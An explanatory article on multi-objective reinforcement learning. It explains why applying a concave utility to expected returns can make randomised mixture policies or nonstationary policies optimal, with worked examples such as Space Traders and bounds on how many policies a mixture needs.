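# Randomised and time-varying policies when utility is applied to expected returns

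## What does it mean to apply a utility to expected returns?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. Textbook versions have a single objective, but many real problems have several. A reservoir operator wants hydroelectric power and irrigation water without floods, and a patient wants a cure with few side effects. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the agent a list of rewards, one per objective. One way of acting may do better on one objective and worse on another, so somebody has to supply a utility function, a rule that turns the list into a single number to maximise.

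One can apply a utility function to the average result over many runs or to the result of each run. The two methods can give opposite rankings of the same options. When the utility function is applied to the average and rewards balance between objectives, the best policy may be random or change over time, and it's possible that no fixed rule does as well.

### The decision process and its policies

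The standard model is a Markov decision process with vector rewards. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ, and a reward function that gives a vector with one entry for each of two or more objectives. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

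An episode is one run of this process, from a starting state to the end. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1. The return vector of an episode is the discounted sum of its reward vectors,

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

In tasks with a fixed number of steps, G is usually the plain sum, without a discount. G is random because the environment and the agent's behaviour may involve chance. Its average, E[G], is the expected return vector.

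A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and nonstationary if it also depends on the time or on what has happened before. Either kind can be deterministic, meaning that it fixes one action, or randomised, meaning that it sets the probabilities of several actions and draws one. Suppose an agent stays in a single state and at every step takes action A, B or C. "Always A" is stationary and deterministic. "A on odd steps, B on even steps" is nonstationary and deterministic. "Toss a fair coin between A and B at every step" is stationary and randomised, and we call it a per-step randomised policy. If the coin's bias changes during the episode, the policy is nonstationary and randomised.

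Unlike all of these, a mixture policy draws one deterministic policy at random when the episode starts and follows it to the end, so the agent tosses its coin once and then plays all A or all B. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, point out that a mixture's expected return is the average of the expected returns of the policies it draws from, weighted by the probability of drawing each. Mixtures can therefore reach any point in the convex hull of those returns, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

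With a single reward, any two expected returns can be compared. With several rewards, the expected return is a vector, and Pareto dominance gives only a partial order. One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. So (1.5, 1.5) dominates (1, 1), while (3, 0) and (1, 1) are incomparable. A utility function u settles the incomparable cases by giving each vector a score. The only nearly universal requirement is that u be increasing, so that more of one objective, other things equal, never lowers the score.

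### Average first, or utility first

The utility of the expected return averages the return vectors and then applies u:

u(E[G]).

The expected utility of the return applies u to each episode's return vector and then averages:

E[u(G)].

The literature calls the two criteria "scalarised expected returns" (SER) and "expected scalarised returns" (ESR), where "scalarise" means to turn a vector into one number. The names are easy to confuse, but each lists the operations in its formula from the outside in, so SER has the utility outside and the expectation inside. Roughly, SER fits a policy that runs many times for someone who depends on the total across runs, while ESR fits someone who gets a single run.

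One much-used paper, *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2021), swaps the two formulas, giving u(E[G]) for ESR and E[u(G)] for SER. Its prose describes both criteria correctly and its worked examples follow the prose, so only the two equations are wrong. The same three researchers label the formulas correctly in a later paper, *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024).

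A third option is to apply u to the reward vector at every step and add up the results, as Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) discuss in *It's a matter of timescale*. This suits immediate harms, such as a collision whose damage grows faster than its force. It is a different criterion from ESR. For example, take u = √v₁ + √v₂ and an episode that gives the reward (1, 1) twice. The return is (2, 2), which has utility 2√2, about 2.83, whereas the utilities of the two steps add up to 4. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) uses "ESR" for the step-by-step version and notes that the whole-episode version differs. Here ESR always means the utility of a whole episode's return.

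If u is linear, meaning a weighted sum such as w₁v₁ + w₂v₂, SER and ESR give every policy the same score, because the weighted sum of the averages equals the average of the weighted sums. Ordinary single-reward methods then apply.

### Concave utilities and Jensen's inequality

Most interest attaches to utilities that are concave. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex functions*, define the property through two points. For any vectors x and y and any weight θ between 0 and 1, a concave u satisfies

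u(θx + (1 − θ)y) ≥ θu(x) + (1 − θ)u(y).

If the utility is concave, the utility of an average is at least the average of the utilities. The square root is a simple example. Raising v from 0 to 1 adds 1 to √v, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only about 0.41. When the utility is a sum of square roots, an extra unit therefore adds most when it goes to the objective with the lowest return. This is why people who care about fairness between objectives, or about risk, use concave functions. A common choice is Nash social welfare, the sum of the logarithms of the objectives.

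Applying the two-point rule repeatedly extends it to averages over any number of outcomes. The general statement is Jensen's inequality:

u(E[G]) ≥ E[u(G)] for every concave u.

A policy's SER score is therefore never below its ESR score. The two are equal when every episode returns the same vector, and they can differ widely when episodes balance the objectives differently. The inequality compares two ways of scoring the same policy, so it doesn't show that SER is the better criterion. A policy can have a high SER score even when every episode has low utility.

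For convex functions, the inequality reverses. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) uses u = v₁² + v₂² to show that the two criteria can disagree. An even chance of (3, 0) or (0, 3) has utility 9 if we apply u to each outcome and then average, but 4.5 if we average the outcomes first and then apply u.

### Three options and a coin

Suppose an episode consists of one choice among three options. Option A gives (3, 0), option B gives (0, 3) and option C gives (1, 1). These numbers come from an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from D. J. White. Let the utility be u = √v₁ + √v₂, and add a fourth behaviour that chooses between A and B by flipping a fair coin.

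| Behaviour | Average return | SER: u(E[G]) | ESR: E[u(G)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (3, 0) | √3 ≈ 1.73 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Always B | (0, 3) | √3 ≈ 1.73 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Always C | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Fair coin between A and B | (1.5, 1.5) | 2√1.5 ≈ 2.45 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |

Under SER, the coin has the highest utility, and C is the best deterministic policy. Under ESR, C has the highest expected utility, and the coin has the same expected utility as A or B alone, because every episode returns either (3, 0) or (0, 3), and both have utility √3.

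Among all ways of randomising over the three options, the fair coin is best under SER, and none beats C under ESR. Any random choice has an average whose entries add up to at most 3, and √v₁ + √v₂ is then largest when both entries are 1.5, which is the coin's average. Under ESR, any random choice scores a weighted average of 1.73, 1.73 and 2, which cannot exceed 2. The coin does not have to be fair to beat C under SER. If it lands on A with probability p, its average is (3p, 3 − 3p), which beats C for every p between about 3% and 97%.

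The coin's average also Pareto-dominates C's return, so an agent that maximises ESR picks a policy whose expected return is worse on both objectives than another available policy's. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* proves that this can happen even with one state, one step and a concave utility that strictly increases in each objective. The agent's choice is not a mistake, because someone who gets one episode never receives (1.5, 1.5).

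The same reversal occurs with logarithmic utility and no zero returns. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three options, (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), where utility is the sum of the logarithms, which equals the logarithm of the product. Choosing between (9, 1) and (1, 9) with a fair coin gives an expected return of (5, 5), which scores log 25 under SER, while (4, 4) scores log 16. Under ESR, (4, 4) still scores log 16 but the coin toss scores log 9.

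The example also shows why an agent may need memory under ESR. Suppose the agent has already collected (2, 0) before choosing. The final returns are now (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), with products 11, 24 and 27, so the best choice changes from the middle option to the last. An agent that may or may not have collected (2, 0) needs to remember whether it did. The best policy under ESR is therefore, in general, nonstationary in the sense defined above, because its action depends on the rewards so far.

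The difficulty with SER is instead that an action's contribution depends on the expected return of the whole policy, so, as Kim and colleagues stress, we can't judge actions one at a time from local information. For example, if the agent nearly always takes A, an occasional B greatly raises the utility of the average return, but if it nearly always takes B, one more B lowers it. A standard solution is to optimise over occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure records how often, in expectation and with discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. Multiplying these frequencies by the reward vectors and summing gives E[G], so the expected return is linear in the occupancy measure. Maximising a concave u over all achievable occupancy measures is a convex optimisation problem, for which there are well-developed methods.

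Jensen's inequality also biases estimates made from samples. Suppose we estimate the coin's SER score by averaging the returns of two episodes and applying u. The estimate is 2.45 if the tosses differ and 1.73 if they agree. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages 2.09, which is 0.36 too low. The error shrinks only with more episodes per estimate. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this kind of bias in gradient estimates as the central obstacle. It gives a sampling scheme that gets within ε of the optimum with on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best rate for a single reward.

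### A threshold is a concave utility too

Many practical requirements look nothing like a square root. "Be as fast as possible, but succeed at least 88% of the time" is a rule with a limit in it. Vamplew and colleagues use this very rule in a small test problem, Space Traders, in which a ship delivers cargo to another planet and flies home. On each leg it can take a slow safe route, a quicker route with pirates, or an unreliable teleporter. The first objective pays 1 for a safe return and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of success. The second is minus the time taken. As a utility the rule reads

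u(v) = v₂ if v₁ ≥ 0.88, and u(v) = −∞ otherwise.

The value minus infinity may look like a trick, but it is ordinary practice in convex analysis; the lecture notes *Convex and concave functions* let concave functions take it from the outset. (Vamplew and colleagues write v₁ > 0.88. For their nine deterministic policies it makes no difference, since none succeeds exactly 88% of the time.)

To see that this u is concave, take two vectors x and y and a weighted average that gives positive weight to both. If x or y misses the threshold, the same weighted average of their utilities is minus infinity, and the utility of the average cannot be lower than that. If both meet the threshold, so does their average. Since u equals v₂ there, which is linear, the utility of the average equals the average of the utilities. The argument requires only that the allowed region contain every average of its own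 points and that the utility be concave inside it.

Constrained reinforcement learning is a special case of maximising a concave utility of the expected return. The usual goal is to minimise one expected cost while keeping others below given limits. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a more general constraint, that the expected return vector must lie in a given convex set. In both cases, the concave utility equals minus the expected cost inside the allowed region and minus infinity outside it. Researchers in this field have long observed that the best policy may have to randomise, and *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) repeats this observation for episodes of fixed length.

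Space Traders also shows that the gap in Jensen's inequality can be infinite. Three of the nine deterministic policies meet the 88% success threshold on average. The fastest of them takes the pirate route out and the safe route back. It succeeds 90% of the time and has an average time score of −14.5, which is its SER utility. In a single episode, however, the success entry is either 1 or 0. One episode in ten fails and has a utility of minus infinity, so the policy's ESR utility is also minus infinity. ESR therefore requires a policy to succeed in every episode, and only the safe route on both legs does so, with a time score of −22.

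This argument depends on the drop at the threshold being infinite. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) defines a threshold utility that gives a fixed reward once an objective reaches its limit and 0 below it. The drop is finite, so the function is not concave and Jensen's inequality can fail. Let the limit and the reward both be 1. A coin toss between results of 0 and 1 has an average result of 0.5, which has a utility of 0, but the average of the two utilities is 0.5. The coin toss therefore scores higher when one applies the utility to each episode than when one applies it to the average result.

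## Why can every fixed deterministic policy fall short?

With a single reward, an agent gains nothing by randomising, because the expected value of a random action is a weighted average of the values of the individual actions and so can't exceed the largest of them. In a finite process with discounted rewards, some stationary deterministic policy is therefore always optimal. Roijers and colleagues cite Howard (1960) for this classical theorem.

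With several objectives, an average of two vectors need not be worse than either of them. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with only one real choice. Going left costs 1 per step on the first objective from then on, and going right costs 1 per step on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total cost is (9, 0) for left and (0, 9) for right. Choosing by a fair coin flip has an expected cost of (4.5, 4.5), and no policy can lower either entry without raising the other. No deterministic policy has this expected cost, even with memory, because only the first action matters.

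### Corners, and the space between them

A process with n states and k actions in each state has kⁿ stationary deterministic policies, so their expected returns form a finite set of points. Mixture policies can achieve any point in the convex hull of that set. In the example with options (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the hull is a triangle with the options at its corners. On this triangle, the utility √v₁ + √v₂ is highest at (1.5, 1.5), the midpoint of the long side, and no deterministic policy achieves that point.

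Whether the best point is a corner depends on the shape of the utility. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the expected returns of the deterministic policies, and let a mixture draw policy i with probability pᵢ. If u is linear,

u(Σ pᵢxᵢ) = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≤ max u(xᵢ),

so no mixture beats the best deterministic policy. If u is convex, Jensen's inequality turns the equals sign into "at most":

u(Σ pᵢxᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≤ max u(xᵢ).

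Again some corner is at least as good as every mixture. If u is concave, the inequality is reversed, so u(Σ pᵢxᵢ) ≥ Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). A mixture then has at least the average utility of the policies in it, but it may not exceed the utility of the best one.

For a smooth concave utility, there is a simple test. Let x* be the expected return of the best stationary deterministic policy and y that of another one. Shifting a little probability from the best policy to the other changes the utility at the rate

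∇u(x*) · (y − x*),

where ∇u(x*) lists the rates at which u rises with each objective at x*. If this number is positive for some y, randomising gives a strict gain. If it is positive for no y, concavity rules out a gain from any mixture. At (1, 1), the gradient of √v₁ + √v₂ is (0.5, 0.5). Moving towards (3, 0) gives 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so a mixture does better.

Suppose that the balanced option gives (2, 2) instead of (1, 1). The utility's gradient there is about (0.35, 0.35), so its initial rate of change towards (3, 0) is 0.35 × 1 − 0.35 × 2 = −0.35. By symmetry, the same holds for (0, 3). Always choosing the balanced option now has utility 2.83, against 2.45 for the coin, and no random choice improves on it. Concavity therefore makes a gain from randomising possible, but the gain also requires the utility to peak between the corners rather than at one of them.

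### No policy of any kind leaves the hull

Even a policy with a memory and its own sources of randomness cannot do better than every mixture. The proof needs only the single-reward theorem. Suppose that some policy had an expected return z outside the hull. A straight line (or, with more objectives, a flat surface) would then separate z from the hull, so there would be weights w such that w · z > w · x for every point x in the hull.

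Suppose the agent receives the single reward w · R at every step, where R is the reward vector. Because expected returns are sums, a policy's expected return in this problem is the dot product of w and its original expected return vector. The policy with return z would therefore beat every stationary deterministic policy in a single-reward problem, contradicting the theorem. So z lies in the hull.

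Roijers and colleagues derive the part of this result that matters for maximisation in two corollaries. The first shows that, for any weights in a linear utility, some stationary deterministic policy is as good as every other policy, including random and nonstationary ones. The second shows that, for every other policy, some mixture of these stationary deterministic policies matches or Pareto-dominates it. For any increasing utility of the expected return, it is therefore enough to search the hull's upper boundary, where no point is Pareto-dominated by another point of the hull.

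Mertens and colleagues describe deterministic policies as the corners of the hull and randomised policies as filling the gaps. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) derives the whole hull from occupancy measures. The achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and each corner belongs to a stationary deterministic policy. Expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so they fill the convex hull of the deterministic policies' returns. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves the same result for the average cost per step of a process that never ends, assuming that, under every stationary policy, the process settles into the same set of states wherever it starts.

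All of these results require the objectives to share one set of transition probabilities. Grand-Clément gives a counterexample in which the agent does not know which of two models is true, and the return in each model counts as one objective. Always playing a₁ returns (1, 0), and always playing a₂ returns (0, 4). Playing a₁ first and a₂ afterwards returns (1, 2), which lies outside the convex hull of the other two points. Action a₁ takes the agent out of the starting state only in the first model, so an agent that is still there after playing a₁ once knows that the second model is true. An ordinary multi-objective process has only one model, so the agent has nothing of this kind to learn.

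Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that, for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, the policies at neighbouring corners of the upper boundary differ in the action they take in just one state. Their algorithm uses this to trace the whole boundary. It finds a first corner by solving one single-reward problem, then finds neighbouring corners by checking the policies that differ from that corner's policy in one state, and repeats the check at each new corner.

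Here, as in geometry, "convex hull" means all the weighted averages of a set of points. In multi-objective papers, the term usually covers only the policies that are best for some weighting of the objectives, as Roijers and colleagues note in a footnote. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) defines it as the policies that no weighted combination of other policies Pareto-dominates. Both multi-objective definitions leave out the lower side of the geometric hull, which no one with an increasing utility needs.

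### Space Traders in full

The Space Traders problem has few enough policies to check them all by hand. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives the numbers below. Each reward lists mission success first and minus the travel time second. A failure on either leg ends the episode.

| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Reward on success | Reward on failure | Mean reward |
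|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | Indirect (I) | 1 | (0, −12) | none | (0, −12) |
| Out | Direct (D) | 0.9 | (0, −6) | (0, −1) | (0, −5.5) |
| Out | Teleport (T) | 0.85 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Back | Indirect (I) | 1 | (1, −10) | none | (1, −10) |
| Back | Direct (D) | 0.9 | (1, −8) | (0, −7) | (0.9, −7.9) |
| Back | Teleport (T) | 0.85 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.85, 0) |

Three routes out and three routes back make nine deterministic policies. Each has a two-letter name, so DI means direct out and indirect back. Under DI, the outward leg takes 5.5 units of time on average and succeeds 90% of the time. The ship makes the return leg, which takes 10, only if the outward leg succeeds. DI's mean return is therefore a time score of −5.5 − 0.9 × 10 = −14.5 and a success chance of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The ship makes each leg at most once, so memory would add no further deterministic policies.

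| Policy | Mean return | Position |
|---|---|---|
| II | (1, −22) | corner of the upper boundary |
| ID | (0.9, −19.9) | DI dominates it |
| IT | (0.85, −12) | TI dominates it |
| DI | (0.9, −14.5) | no single policy dominates it, but mixtures do |
| DD | (0.81, −12.61) | TI dominates it |
| DT | (0.765, −5.5) | no single policy dominates it, but mixtures do |
| TI | (0.85, −8.5) | corner of the upper boundary |
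| TD | (0.765, −6.715) | DT dominates it |
| TT | (0.7225, 0) | corner of the upper boundary |

The upper boundary runs from II to TI to TT. Neighbours on it differ in one leg, as Li and colleagues' theorem predicts. II and TI differ on the way out, and TI and TT differ on the way back. The full geometric hull has six corners because it also includes ID, DD and TD on its lower side.

Of the three policies that meet the 88% success requirement (II, ID and DI), DI is the fastest. Vamplew and colleagues then consider a mixture that draws TI with probability 0.65 and II with probability 0.35 at the start of each episode. Its mean return is

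0.65 × (0.85, −8.5) + 0.35 × (1, −22) = (0.9025, −13.225).

The mixture beats DI on both objectives, so it would be better for any increasing utility of the expected return. It uses TI most of the time, although TI alone misses the 88% requirement.

The mixture still has success to spare. A mixture that draws TI with probability p succeeds with probability 1 − 0.15p, which is exactly 0.88 at p = 0.8. The mean return is then

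0.8 × (0.85, −8.5) + 0.2 × (1, −22) = (0.88, −11.2).

The average time falls from 14.5 to 11.2, or by 23%. Since this point lies on the upper boundary, no policy of any kind can meet the 88% requirement with a shorter average time. (If the requirement is strictly more than 88%, mixtures can come as close to 11.2 as one likes without reaching it.)

The mixture is still faster than DI when only successful missions are counted. Failed teleports take no time, so including them lowers the mixture's average. A successful DI trip takes 6 + 10 = 16. In the 88% mixture, successful trips take 10 under TI and 22 under II, and average 11.2 / 0.88, or about 12.7.

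In the same example, suppose one successful mission is worth λ units of time, so the utility is the weighted sum λv₁ + v₂. TT is best for λ below about 66.7, TI between 66.7 and 90, and II above 90. No value of λ makes DI best. At λ = 90, where II and TI tie at 68, DI has 66.5. A user who insists on a deterministic policy with an 88% success rate wants DI, so no weighted sum will select the policy they want.

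Vamplew and colleagues work through a common method that fails to learn DI. It picks actions state by state, applying the 88% requirement to the estimated return of each action. On the way back, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, so it meets the requirement, and the agent chooses it because it is faster than the indirect route. Only the indirect route out then keeps the total chance of success above 88%. The agent ends up with ID, which has the same chance of success as DI but takes 5.4 units longer on average. The right route back depends on how much risk the agent took on the way out, and the state-by-state test doesn't include that risk.

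Vamplew and colleagues also reproduce an older planning problem, from Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati (2007), in which the agent's options depend on chance. A first action costs 1. With probability 0.2 it leads to a branch where the agent can choose an action that costs 50 and always succeeds, or one that costs 10 and succeeds 50% of the time. With probability 0.8 it leads to a branch where the agent can choose an action that costs 30 and succeeds 75% of the time, or give up at no further cost. The aim is to succeed at least 60% of the time at the lowest expected cost.

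The best deterministic plan pays 10 in the rare branch and 30 in the common one. It costs 27 and succeeds 70% of the time, although the user asked for only 60%. The cheaper plan, which gives up in the common branch, costs 3 and succeeds only 10% of the time. Choosing the first plan with probability 5/6 and the second with probability 1/6 gives exactly 60% success at a cost of 23. As in Space Traders, the best deterministic policy exceeds the requirement because the next cheaper one misses it, whereas a mixture can meet it exactly.

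### Which kinds of policy suffice?

Roijers and colleagues use these results to build a taxonomy that sorts problems by the utility function, whether the user accepts randomised policies, and whether the user's exact utility is known when the agent plans. One policy is enough if the utility is known; otherwise, the agent needs a set of policies from which the user can choose later. A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every weighted sum of the objectives. A Pareto coverage set contains, for every possible policy, one that equals or dominates it.

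| What the user needs | Linear utility | Any increasing utility |
|---|---|---|
| One policy, deterministic | A stationary deterministic policy | A deterministic policy, possibly nonstationary |
| One policy, possibly random | A stationary deterministic policy | A mixture of stationary deterministic policies |
| A set of deterministic policies | A convex coverage set of stationary deterministic policies | A Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, possibly nonstationary |
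| A set of possibly random policies | A convex coverage set of stationary deterministic policies | The same convex coverage set, with its mixtures |

The word "nonstationary" appears only where the user rules out randomising. D. J. White showed in 1982 that an agent that isn't allowed to randomise can sometimes get a similar average by alternating between actions over time.

Much of the field computes Pareto coverage sets, but Roijers and colleagues argue that an agent needs one only when the utility is nonlinear and unknown in advance, and the user accepts only deterministic policies. They had not seen this stated before. If the utility is linear or the user accepts randomised policies, the smaller convex coverage set is enough. If the utility is nonlinear but known and the policy must be deterministic, the agent needs only one policy, but that policy may lie outside the convex coverage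 set, as DI does. In Space Traders, three policies (II, TI and TT) suffice if the user accepts mixtures. Without mixtures, the agent must also keep DI and DT. Banning randomness therefore enlarges the set of candidates as well as lowering the best achievable utility. Roijers and colleagues still think the ban can be right, for example when the policy determines a patient's treatment.

The survey states that with a nonlinear utility, both deterministic and random policies can benefit from remembering past rewards, but this needs a qualification. In its example, the utility is the smaller of two returns. The agent arrives in a state having collected either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and it can then take (4, 4) or (0, 5). An agent that remembers what it collected takes (0, 5) after (5, 0), for a total of (5, 5), and (4, 4) after (3, 3), for a total of (7, 7).

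Suppose that the two histories are equally likely. The agent with a memory has an expected return of (6, 6), which has utility 6. A forgetful agent that always takes (4, 4) gets (8, 5.5), with utility 5.5, and one that always takes (0, 5) gets (4, 6.5), with utility 4. But a forgetful agent that uses a fair coin to choose between the two actions also gets (6, 6). So when utility is applied to the expected return, memory helps a deterministic agent here but gives no advantage over randomising. This agrees with the hull argument, which covers policies with memory. When utility is applied to each episode's return, memory is better than randomising, because the agent that tosses a coin sometimes ends up with (9, 4) or (3, 8).

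### Fairness as a case

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat each objective as the interest of one user and score a policy by a concave utility, the generalised Gini welfare function. To compute it, one sorts the expected returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum in which the lowest return has the largest weight. With two users and weights 0.8 and 0.2, the welfare is

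0.8 × (lower return) + 0.2 × (higher return).

This function satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, which holds that a transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one raises welfare if it is smaller than the gap between them. Mixing policies that favour different users makes such transfers between expected returns. In the three-option example, (3, 0) and (0, 3) each have welfare 0.6, and (1, 1) has welfare 1. A fair coin toss between the first two has expected return (1.5, 1.5) and welfare 1.5.

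With two users, the Gini function is linear on each side of the line where their returns are equal, so its highest value on the upper boundary must occur at a corner or on that line. If randomising gives a strict gain, it does so by making the two expected returns equal.

Siddique and colleagues' proposition on "the optimality of stochastic policies for fairness" states that some random policy has welfare at least as high as the best deterministic policy's. This is trivially true, because a deterministic policy is a random policy that gives one action probability 1. The proposition is weaker than their conclusion that searching only deterministic policies is insufficient. Whether randomness brings a strict gain depends on the problem. With the options (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2), for example, the balanced option has welfare 2 and no random choice does better.

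The proof does not establish a strict gain either. It combines Jensen's inequality with the claim that the average welfare of the deterministic policies in some mixture is at least the welfare of the best one. This claim holds only if every policy in the mixture ties for best. Suppose (1, 1) is available alongside (3, 0) and (0, 3). The best deterministic welfare is then 1, while a fair coin between (3, 0) and (0, 3) has welfare 1.5, even though the average welfare of its two policies is only 0.6. The argument therefore does not cover the typical case, in which a mixture of individually poor policies beats a better compromise.

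A companion proposition, that the convex coverage set contains a fair optimum, is true only if the set includes mixtures. In the same example, the deterministic policies that are best for some weighted sum are (3, 0) and (0, 3), each with welfare 0.6, and even the compromise (1, 1) is fairer than both. The proof fails because it chooses the best policy separately for each fixed ordering of the users. If the first user's return has weight 0.8, then (3, 0) scores 2.4, but the Gini function gives that weight to the worse-off user, who here is the second.

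The experiments give better evidence that strict gains occur in practice. Siddique and colleagues trained three versions of their algorithm: one with stationary policies, one that remembers past rewards, and one that remembers and randomises. They tested them on a conservation problem with sea otters and the abalone they eat, on a grid world with three resources, and on advertising for seven products. The randomising version reached the highest welfare in the first two problems. They also measured how much of the space of possible returns each set of policies covers. On this measure, the randomising version scored 2.91 in the conservation problem, against 2.34 for the version with memory alone. In the advertising problem the scores were 10.62 and 10.51, with a spread of about 2.4 on each, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiments compare learning algorithms, so part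 of any gap may reflect how well each algorithm learned rather than how good its best possible policy is.

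## How is a mixture policy constructed, and how many policies must it contain?

A mixture policy is a list of deterministic policies with a probability for each. Roijers and colleagues credit the usual way of building one to Vamplew, Dazeley, Barker and Kelarev (2009). Vamplew and colleagues used ordinary single-reward learning to find policies optimal for different weighted sums of the objectives, then combined them into a mixture that suits the nonlinear utility. They proposed two ways of deriving the mixture, and found that mixtures matched a user's preferences better than deterministic policies alone could.

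### From weights to probabilities

The first step is to find the corners of the upper boundary, which in Space Traders does not require listing all nine policies. As before, let a successful mission be worth λ units of time. The best policy is II, with mean return (1, −22), when λ is very large, and TT, with mean return (0.7225, 0), when λ is 0. These two policies tie at λ = 22/0.2775, or about 79.3. Solving the single-reward problem at that λ gives a third policy, TI, which is a new corner because it scores 58.9, against 57.3 for the other two.

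The search then applies the same test to each pair of neighbours, which tie at the values found earlier, λ = 90 and about 66.7. No policy beats the tied pair at either value, so the search ends after five single-reward problems. Roijers and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many weights, so a learner that tries many of them can't be sure of covering them all. With two objectives, taking each new weight from a tie avoids this difficulty, because solving each problem either finds a corner or confirms an edge.

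The second step is to find where on the boundary the utility peaks. With two objectives and an increasing concave utility, the utility has a single peak along the upper boundary, although the peak may be flat. If it lies strictly between two corners a and b, then at the best point x

∇u(x) · (a − b) = 0,

which means that shifting a little probability from one policy to the other changes nothing. Take options A and B, with returns (3, 0) and (0, 3), and suppose that the first objective matters more, so that u = 2√v₁ + √v₂. Drawing A with probability p gives an average of (3p, 3 − 3p). The condition becomes 1/√p = 1/(2√(1 − p)), so p = 0.8. The average return is then (2.4, 0.6), with utility 3.87, while the best deterministic choice, A, has 3.46.

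If the best point x is already known, policy a needs the probability (xᵢ − bᵢ)/(aᵢ − bᵢ), where i is any objective on which a and b differ. For the 88% mixture in Space Traders, TI's probability is (0.88 − 1)/(0.85 − 1) = 0.8, as before.

Running the mixture then takes only one random draw per episode, but the agent has to store every policy on the list and remember which one it drew.

### Why the policies must share a face

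A mixture of II and TT that succeeds 88% of the time must draw II with probability 0.568, and its average time is 12.5. The mixture of TI and II with the same success rate takes 11.2 on average. The first mixture is slower because the line between II and TT passes below TI, even though II and TT are both corners of the upper boundary.

A learning algorithm can also start from a poor pair. Shelton's (2001) algorithm, as Roijers and colleagues describe it, first learned the best policy for each objective separately, then used these policies as a starting mixture and improved it by hill-climbing. In Space Traders, the starting policies would be II (best for success) and TT (best for time), which is the poor pair.

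If a mixture's return lies on the upper boundary, the mixture is best for some weights w. Its weighted score is the average of its policies' scores, which can equal the maximum only if every policy reaches the maximum. So all the policies in the mixture must tie for best under the same weights. Geometrically, their returns lie on a common face of the hull, which is an edge when there are two objectives. II and TT tie at λ = 79.3, but TI beats both there, so mixing II and TT does not give a return on the upper boundary.

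Roijers and colleagues say that the line between any two of the mixed policies should lie on the boundary surface. This condition is enough for two objectives but not for three. Suppose that four policies return (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1.2, 1.2, 1.2). The line between any two of the first three lies on the boundary surface. For example, (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) tie for best under the weights (1, 1, 0.25), with a score of 3 against 2.7 for the fourth policy. Yet drawing each of the first three with probability 1/3 gives (1, 1, 1), which is worse than the fourth policy on every objective. Each pair of the first three ties for best under some set of positive weights, but no single set makes all three best.

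### How many policies are enough?

By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of that set. With two objectives, three policies are therefore enough for any achievable return, and some returns need all three. For example, if three policies have expected returns of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), achieving (1.3, 1.3) requires mixing them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Two policies are not enough because this point is inside the triangle formed by the three returns, while a mixture of any two lies on an edge.

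However, no one with an increasing utility would choose (1.3, 1.3), since (1.5, 1.5) is also achievable. One policy fewer is enough for the returns that such a person might want. Luo and Pappas prove this for average costs per step, with K objectives and a strictly increasing scalarisation function (here, one that gets worse whenever any cost rises). An optimal policy must be Pareto-optimal, so its cost vector lies on a face of the achievable set, which has at most K − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, applied within that face, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough. The proof relies only on the shape of the achievable set, so it also applies to discounted returns in a finite process.

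This bound cannot be lowered in general. Let three options return (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and let the utility be the sum of the logarithms of the expected returns. Any mixture that leaves out an option has an expected return of 0 on one objective, so its utility is minus infinity. The best mixture uses all three equally. The same construction works for any number of objectives.

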